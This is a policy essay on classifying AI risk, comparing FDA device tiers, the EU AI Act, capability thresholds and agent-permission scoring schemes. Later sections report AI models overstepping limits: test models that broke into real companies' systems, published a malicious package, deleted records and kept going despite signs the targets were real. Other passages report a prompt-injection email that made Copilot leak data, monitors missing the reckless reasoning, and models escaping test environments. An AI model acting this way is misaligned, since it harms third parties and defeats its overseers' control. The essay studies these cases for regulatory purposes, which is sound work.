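The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability that no test has established. It would prefer to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where a system is unreliable. Several of the FDA's ten elements are tasks of this kind, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But the Chamber is right about the risk to the public, because a patient who hears that a chatbot passed the same kind of exam as a doctor may trust it with questions the exam didn't cover.

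The FDA's method also depends on intended use more than the analogy suggests. A doctor's exam covers medicine as a whole, but the agency would choose the elements, pass marks and clinical confirmation to suit the maker's stated purpose. Under competency assessment, a maker would therefore still have to state a purpose, though it would not have to list every case. If a maker claimed that its general-purpose chatbot answered any medical question, the chatbot could at least take a broad exam, which is more informative than an automatic category IV. If the maker stated no medical purpose and the FDA did not infer one, the chatbot would never have to take the exam.

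## Severity outside medicine, and harms that are not errors

The same general-purpose model may discuss chest pain, rank job applicants and repair a company's software. Part of the medical approach carries over easily to non-medical tasks, because software can inform, drive or make a decision about a loan just as it can about a drug. Severity is harder to transfer because the 2014 matrix bases it on the state of the patient's condition, and a loan application involves no such condition.

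### What medicine supplies

Harm is fairly easy to grade in medicine. Doctors broadly agree that death is worse than disability and disability worse than a rash. An output usually concerns one identifiable patient, who can be examined later to see what happened. A regulator can also judge an output against a professional standard, roughly what a competent doctor would have done. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each of these conditions holds in four other fields.

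| Field | Agreed scale of harm | One identifiable person | Professional standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | No | Yes, but unfairness often shows only across many applicants | Weak, apart from discrimination law |
| Credit | Partly, in money | Yes | Partly, since lenders can check who repaid |
| Law | Partly, in damages and sentences | Yes, but the opposing side is also affected | Yes, lawyers need a licence |
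| Software operations | Within a company, by length and extent of an outage | Often nobody in particular | Varies between companies |

Suppose 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified, apply for 100 jobs, and a screening program selects 60 men and 40 women. With an even split, ten more women would have been hired, but nobody can say which ten. Each rejection looks acceptable on its own, so a scheme that grades one output at a time would miss the harm.

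In software operations, severity depends on where a command runs. A command that deletes a folder does no harm on a test machine but can destroy a company's records on a live server. A doctor can usually see that a patient is seriously ill before any software runs, but an instruction to delete a folder may give no sign of how much harm it could do.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in 2024, has no severity scale to apply, so it lists uses instead. Marsfeldt and colleagues describe its four risk levels. The Act prohibits some practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems, including most chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It adds no requirements for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters.

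The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to Cooley. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also mentions the administration of justice. The closest match to software operations is critical digital infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard places under the infrastructure entry.

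This list serves as the severity scale, but it has only two levels, listed and unlisted. It covers both a tool that screens applicants for a summer job and one that helps a judge apply the law. It probably doesn't cover an agent that can delete a small company's customer records.

The Act also has a substitute for significance. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the classification rules, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The maker must intend the system for at least one of these purposes:

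1. performing a narrow procedural task;
2. improving the result of something a person has already done;
3. detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. preparing for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically. The rule for Annex III is therefore

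high-risk = listed use, and either profiling or no exemption

The table applies this to software for hiring. The results are readings of the rule, not official decisions.

| What the software does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Translates applications | Exempt, as preparation |
| Copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Polishes an interview report that a manager has written | Exempt, as an improvement to completed work |
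| Ranks applicants for a manager to consider | High-risk, because it profiles them |

The first two results follow published examples. A recital in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts translation and file handling as preparation. The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

The exemption sets a lower threshold than the 2014 matrix does. The AI Act treats a ranking that a manager is free to ignore as high-risk, while under the IMDRF's terms it would only inform a decision, the lowest level of significance. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines keep a listed system in the high-risk group even if a person takes part in the decision, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. The form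 of review may still help a maker show that one of the four conditions applies. This approach is more cautious than that of device law, and it is better supported, since doctors in the studies of human review caught only a third to a half of plausible wrong diagnoses.

A maker also cannot qualify for the exemption by dividing a hiring agent into a translator, a sorter and a ranker. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that part of a larger system, including an agentic one, cannot use the exemption if the parts' joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields notes an exception for components that are genuinely separable and purely procedural.

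Makers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to Cooley, the Parliament and the member states kept it and simplified the procedure.

### General-purpose systems under the Act

In device law, a maker that states no medical purpose usually stays outside the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take nearly the opposite approach to systems presented as broadly applicable. If the maker does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough when the maker's examples or marketing promote the use.

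This means makers would no longer benefit from saying little about what their system is for. It is also as blunt as category IV, because a broadly promoted assistant would be high-risk whether one user in ten or one in a million used it to screen job applicants. The maker could still avoid the high-risk classification by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, though some people would presumably keep using the assistant for them. The guidelines will not be binding even once the Commission adopts them.

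A company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a hiring tool becomes responsible for the tool. Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) will require the original developer to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This requirement resembles the master file that the FDA is considering, but it is compulsory. It does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a cautious developer has good reason to include that restriction.

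### Medical devices and the dates

Annex I covers products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical software in class IIa or above meets both conditions, while software in class I generally does not.

For medical software, the AI Act's severity scale comes mostly from device law. If the proposed rewrite of Rule 11 moves a program from class IIa to class I, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also stop applying to it, unless Annex III lists its use.

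The 2026 regulation keeps the two assessments together. Makers follow the procedure in device law, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. Legislators moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements apply to a product only through the law for its own sector. They left medical devices where they were, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), its plan to reform device law, would amend the same annex.

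None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards were late, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

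A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the others as still in development.

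### Correct outputs that do harm

The AI Act shows that both factors of the 2014 matrix can be redefined for other fields. But any table of severity and significance accounts only for harm that begins with a wrong output. In the earlier formula for the probability of harm, e × a × h, e is the probability that the output is wrong, so the formula gives zero when the output is right.

If a model correctly identifies a weakness in a hospital's network, the hospital's engineers could use the answer to fix it, or an extortionist could use it to lock the patient records. Making the model more accurate helps both. Tests of competence therefore don't measure this danger, though a high score may be a sign of it.

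Classification by purpose misses it too. The Commission's draft guidelines point out that foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside a system's intended purpose.

EU law now deals directly with one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from placing on the market systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if the maker intends the system for this. It also applies if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A maker of a general image editor therefore cannot avoid the ban just by stating a harmless purpose.

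This model is promising, but it works because legislators could specify which output to forbid. A description of a network weakness is harmful only when certain people have it, so a similar ban would also keep it from engineers who want to repair the weakness.

### Harm to people who are not the user

The 2014 matrix grades the patient's condition, so if an app wrongly tells a man with epilepsy that he is fit to drive, the danger to pedestrians doesn't affect the app's category. Harm to third parties arises in a minority of medical cases but is routine in law, because advice that wins a case for one side leaves the other side worse off.

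Outsiders can also cause the harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without any action by the user. The flaw has since been fixed, but it came from a weakness common in agents, which can follow instructions contained in text they are only supposed to read.

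Significance is hard to define in such a case. The user asked no question and made no decision, so the output did not inform or drive anything. The people whose data leaked might never have used the assistant.

### Rare errors and many users

Suppose people send a general-purpose assistant 40 million requests a day, and one answer in ten million contains an error that seriously injures someone. A hospital program makes such errors at a far higher rate per use but is used far less often. Both figures are invented.

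| | Assistant | Hospital program |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per output | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Outputs per day | 40 million | 200 |
| Serious injuries per year | 1,460 | About 7 |

Each answer from the assistant is 1,000 times safer than an output from the hospital program, but the assistant injures 200 times as many people. A scheme that grades single outputs would rate the hospital program as riskier.

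That may be the right order for some purposes, since benefits also grow with the number of users. If the assistant's users would otherwise rely on worse advice, it may prevent more injuries than it causes. The risk per answer, compared with the alternative, is therefore the better guide to whether a product should be on sale. The total is more useful for deciding how much effort to put into safety, because halving the error rate would prevent 730 injuries a year for the assistant and about four for the hospital program.

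Testing before release cannot establish that the rate of serious errors is below one in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent tests without a serious error, which is about as many requests as the assistant receives in 18 hours.

Repetition can also make each error worse. Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, each of which uses a different screening program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, an error shuts her out of all five jobs.

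A category fixed before sale can hardly reflect the number of users, because that number is not in the statement of intended use and may grow tenfold in a year. EU law on online services shows one way to handle this by adding duties once a platform passes 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission will supervise AI systems that are part of such platforms or themselves qualify as such platforms.

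### Agents that are wrong about their setting

People can also misjudge severity when they are wrong about the environment the software is running in. A hospital might test an ordering agent on a copy of its records without noticing that the link to the pharmacy is live. The test would look harmless on paper, but the pharmacy would fill the agent's orders and send real drugs to the ward.

Something similar happened several times at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were within bounds. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released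 versions have, as is standard in these tests.

| Model | How it treated its setting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described it as a simulation | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
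| An internal research model | Concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

On the FDA's 2026 grid, the exercises as planned would have been fully autonomous with no consequences, since nobody owned the targets. In practice, the consequences fell on companies that had no part in the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7's victim shared only a name with the fictional target, and that the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

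When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. It largely withdrew this explanation in a later assessment. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

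By contrast, Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission to attack it. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised. Correct information about the setting would therefore have helped in some of these cases, but a regulator could not rely on it in all of them.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also reports that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

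Unauthorised actions can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The problem for a risk tier is easiest to see in a duller case. Suppose an agent clears out test databases, and one in 1,000 of the databases labelled as tests is in fact live. If S is the harm from deleting a live database and q is the probability that the label is wrong, then

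expected harm per deletion = q × S

With S at 100,000 units, each deletion has an expected harm of 100 units, but a scheme that relied on the label would count it as zero. If q is unknown, a regulator could apply the IMDRF's advice on unknown failure rates and set q to 1, grading the agent as if every setting were real.

Checking the agent's own account of its setting is a weaker protection. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

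### How far device law reaches

Defenders of device law can reply that other rules address harms the risk category was never meant to cover. In Europe, makers must reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse and protect other people as well as patients and users. In the United States, makers of connected devices must submit plans for finding and fixing security flaws. Both systems require reports of serious incidents, so a fault that recurs across many patients can lead to a recall.

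These duties work well for a narrow product. The maker of an insulin pump can list the ways an attacker might change the dose and block them, and it does not have to consider whether someone could use the pump to attack other systems. Cybersecurity rules protect a device from attack, but they do little about a product that helps its user attack something else. The duty to anticipate misuse is broader, but it works only if the maker can list the likely misuses, and those of a general-purpose model are as open-ended as its uses.

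The duties also apply to a product only after its stated purpose has brought it under the law, and they do not move it to a higher class. They do not apply to a chatbot with no medical purpose, however many people it could harm. The models in Anthropic's tests were not medical devices, and Annex III has no obvious entry for a hacking exercise. The European Commission was nevertheless questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

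Device law is least useful for AI agents when dealing with mistakes about setting. The maker of a defibrillator with a training mode can build a switch that disconnects the shock and test that the switch works. Anthropic's exercises relied only on a sentence in the prompt, and that sentence was false. The company believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

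## Tiers set by a model's capability or an agent's permissions

A regulator that cannot rely on a model's stated purpose can instead grade what the model is able to do and what each deployment lets it do. Both mattered in Anthropic's hacking exercises, in which skilled models had an open internet connection.

### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act classifies AI systems by use but general-purpose models by capability. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

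A higher tier covers models with "systemic risk". According to European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, a model can enter this tier in two ways:

1. It has high-impact capabilities, as measured by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
2. The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

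By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Doubling both figures gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, above it.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman gives developers two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once they reach the threshold or learn that they will. But compute is only a proxy for ability. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 could be matched three years later by one that took 5 × 10²⁴, to which the presumption would not apply. Meanwhile, as training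 budgets grow, unremarkable models pass the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, includes an alternative that combines scores on existing tests of science, mathematics and programming into one weighted measure. This is closer to the Act's sense of capability, but it would need frequent updating because the best models soon score near the maximum on these tests.

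*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires developers in the higher tier to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attackers, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The duties are the same whether people use the model for help with homework or for advice about chest pain. But context can affect which developers have these duties, because the European Commission may consider the number of users and access to tools when it adds a model to the tier.

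The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about the duties in Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

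The Commission may not be able to use these powers quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier, in July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

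### Developers' thresholds and state laws

Several developers test their models directly for dangerous capabilities. Under a typical framework, the developer names a capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for such weapons. Anthropic could make this decision without knowing what customers would use the model for. The protections blocked certain answers and made the model harder to steal.

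These frameworks cover the harm that correct answers can cause, which the medical schemes miss. For example, they test whether a model can correctly answer questions about a pathogen. Their obvious weakness is that the developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results while competing with other developers.

Some American states have given the frameworks legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws leave developers to set the capability thresholds, so a developer that sets them high has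 less to do.

### Five roles for the user

A model stays in the same capability tier whether it can only write text or controls a hospital's servers, but its permissions matter a great deal in an attack. Qi and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction may make a chatbot produce misleading text, while the same instruction can lead an agent to run unauthorised code or do something irreversible.

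Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their five levels describe the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over |
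| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is blocked or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Takes no input; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day.

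The same level name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside one that describes the AI's role, on which a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A hospital that bought a "consultant-level" agent could therefore get one that leads the work or one that contributes only when asked.

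Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. Testers would find the level by first running the agent without help, then increasing user involvement until it succeeded often enough. The result depends on the tasks, because an agent might manage easy ones alone and need advice on hard ones.

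They also warn that an approver can face risks similar to an observer's if the approver only has to click a button. The studies of doctors who accepted wrong advice suggest that this will be common.

### Two ways to score a deployment

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, build on these levels. ARC scores twelve features of a deployment from 1 to 3, including the actions an agent may take, the number of systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, and so does level 5 on Feng's scale. The bottom tier requires a 1 on every feature. In effect,

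tier = highest score on any feature

ARC also averages the scores, which is meant to separate the bottom tier from the middle one. But the average can't change the result, because it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or higher.

Like the highest-category rule in the 2014 matrix, this stops harmless features from offsetting a dangerous one. But with twelve features, most agents end up near the top. If each feature independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be in the top tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as examples, four are in the top tier and none is in the bottom one. They expect code autocomplete to be in the bottom tier, but their scores put it in the middle because it has session memory and may have access to confidential code.

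The scores can also be doubtful. Under ARC's definitions, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3. But in the examples, agents that make purchases and payments score only 1 for the actions they may take. This puts them in the middle tier, below a tool that only gives advice but handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues accept that users may score the same agent differently.

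Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, grade agents for drug development on a ladder of ten steps. An agent on steps 1 to 3 retrieves, summarises or points out patterns. Step 4 applies fixed rules, steps 5 and 6 make recommendations, and step 7 carries out actions that people approved in advance. From step 8 the agent plans its own route to a goal, and at step 10 it changes its own behaviour over time. The step, A, is then multiplied by three factors:

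risk score = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The first two factors run from 1 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo or explain. Patient impact also runs from 1 to 1.5 but is 3 for direct patient care. A score below 5 is low, below 10 moderate, below 20 high and below 35 very high, and anything above 35 is critical. Direct patient care is always rated at least very high, and it is critical if the agent is on step 7 or above.

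Human review does not lower an agent's step in VITAL. One example is a research system that can only read data and needs human approval for its question, patient selection, analysis plan and report. VITAL still places it on step 8, and its indirect effect on patients gives it a score of 8 × 1.25 = 10, which is high. VITAL counts the review later, as a control that the organisation has to test. This seems right, given how much the value of review varied between tasks.

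The step also depends on what Burugupalli and colleagues call effective autonomy, which is what the agent could plausibly do through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. Nominal autonomy is what the workflow allows the agent to do. In Anthropic's exercises, the models were nominally confined to fictional targets but could in fact reach the internet.

VITAL's numbers are illustrative, and organisations may change the factors, but then their scores are no longer comparable. With the illustrative numbers, an agent not involved in direct patient care can score at most 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, so it would never be rated critical, even if it could permanently delete a company's trial records.

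Both schemes are voluntary, and governments have produced little that is comparable. Liu and colleagues note that American guidance on banks' models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents that advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can use.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose a hospital uses one model, trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, in three ways. The first deployment, which has no tools, tells patients whether their chest pain needs emergency care. The second drafts changes to the billing software on an isolated machine, and an engineer edits and tests them before use. The third repairs faults on the hospital's servers overnight, using a live administrator password and without needing approval. The classifications in the table are unofficial readings of each scheme.

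| Scheme | Advises patients | Drafts billing code | Repairs servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 matrix | Category III | None | None |
| EU capability tier | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| User's role | Operator | Collaborator | Observer |
| ARC | Top tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
| VITAL | Very high | Moderate | High |

The matrix ranks the patient adviser highest because it is the only deployment with a medical purpose. Feng's scale ranks it lowest because the patient asks the questions and decides what to do. The capability tier is the same for all three because it describes the model the hospital bought, so the hospital can't use it to decide which deployment to worry about.

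ARC and VITAL combine permissions with consequences, so their rankings are more useful. The patient adviser is in ARC's top tier because it serves the public and handles health data. If full logs keep the transparency factor at 1, its VITAL score is 5 × 3 = 15, and the rule for direct patient care raises its rating to very high. The server agent also scores 15 (8 × 1.5 × 1.25), because its actions are hard to undo and an outage would affect patients indirectly.

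If the administrator password also opens the system for ordering drugs, the server agent's patient factor becomes 3 and its score rises to 36, which is critical, even though its task hasn't changed. The billing agent's score could rise in a similar way if someone had left a copy of the password on its machine. A permission tier is therefore only as accurate as the hospital's knowledge of its passwords and connections, which may be poor in an old network.

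Effective autonomy also depends on capability. A weak model with terminal access may be unable to move from one server to another, while a stronger one may find a flaw that the hospital's engineers missed. If the hospital upgrades the model, the agent may be able to reach more systems with the same permissions. Permission tiers should therefore lapse when the model changes, as Feng's certificates would.

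Permission tiers also work only if whoever deploys the agent wants to restrain it. In November 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 targets, with the agent doing 80 to 90% of the work. Such a group has no reason to limit its agent's permissions, so only the model's developer can impose safeguards. This is the best argument for also having a capability tier.

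### Approval before release

The maker of a class III medical device needs the FDA's approval before selling it. The developer of a systemic-risk model can release it without permission but has to notify the European Commission, which can intervene. Some people want an "FDA for AI" that would require approval for models too.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued for borrowing from drug regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report finds that the FDA's power comes mainly from controlling entry to the market. Companies have to produce evidence about a drug before they can sell it, and this has created knowledge that would not otherwise exist. A fine imposed after the harm is a weaker incentive for a company that can easily pay it. A recall also can't retrieve the copies of a model that anyone can download.

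Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they conclude that a simple version of drug approval would fit the most advanced models badly. The product is hard to define, and its possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them meaningful probabilities. Risks can also spread from one user to others, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model. They leave the option open because better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

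Their point about defining the product is the hardest to answer, because the pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, but a model that a regulator approved as a chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to a server. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, so it can weigh benefits against harms, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses.

Checking a model at release may also be too late. The incidents at Anthropic happened during tests, and one involved an internal research model, so approval tied to sale would not have prevented them. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. A permit for training would come early enough, but the regulator would have little evidence to base it on.

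Regulatory approval makes more sense for specific decisions that are hard to reverse. Two candidates are publishing a highly capable model for anyone to download and giving an agent unsupervised control of critical infrastructure. In both cases the regulator knows what it is being asked to allow.

### Applying the three together

Use, capability and permission tiers can work together because they apply to different parties. A capability tier places duties on the model's developer, a use tier on the company that sells a product for a particular purpose, and a permission tier on the organisation that connects an agent to its systems. EU law already has use and capability tiers. In the hospital example, the company selling the patient adviser would provide clinical evidence, the hospital would give the server agent a restricted password and a reliable off switch, and the model's developer would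 test the model's hacking skills.

Regulators should keep the three results separate. A combined score would hide which party has to act, and a maker's good clinical trial could improve that score without making its server agent any safer.

These parties would have to share information. If a developer finds that its new model is much better at breaking into computers, the hospital needs to know before it installs the update. Only the hospital knows which systems its passwords open.

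Even together, the three would miss some products. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²⁴ operations and sells it as a chat app, without medical claims or tools. The app would have no category in the 2014 matrix, no systemic-risk duties and the lowest level of autonomy. If ten million people ask it about chest pain, it could do more harm than all three of the hospital's deployments. ARC would put the app in its top tier because it serves the public, but ARC is voluntary. The Commission can consider the number of users when it adds models to the systemic-risk category, but it can only add models whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones. Covering such an app would require a separate threshold based on its number of users, like the one the EU already applies to large online platforms.
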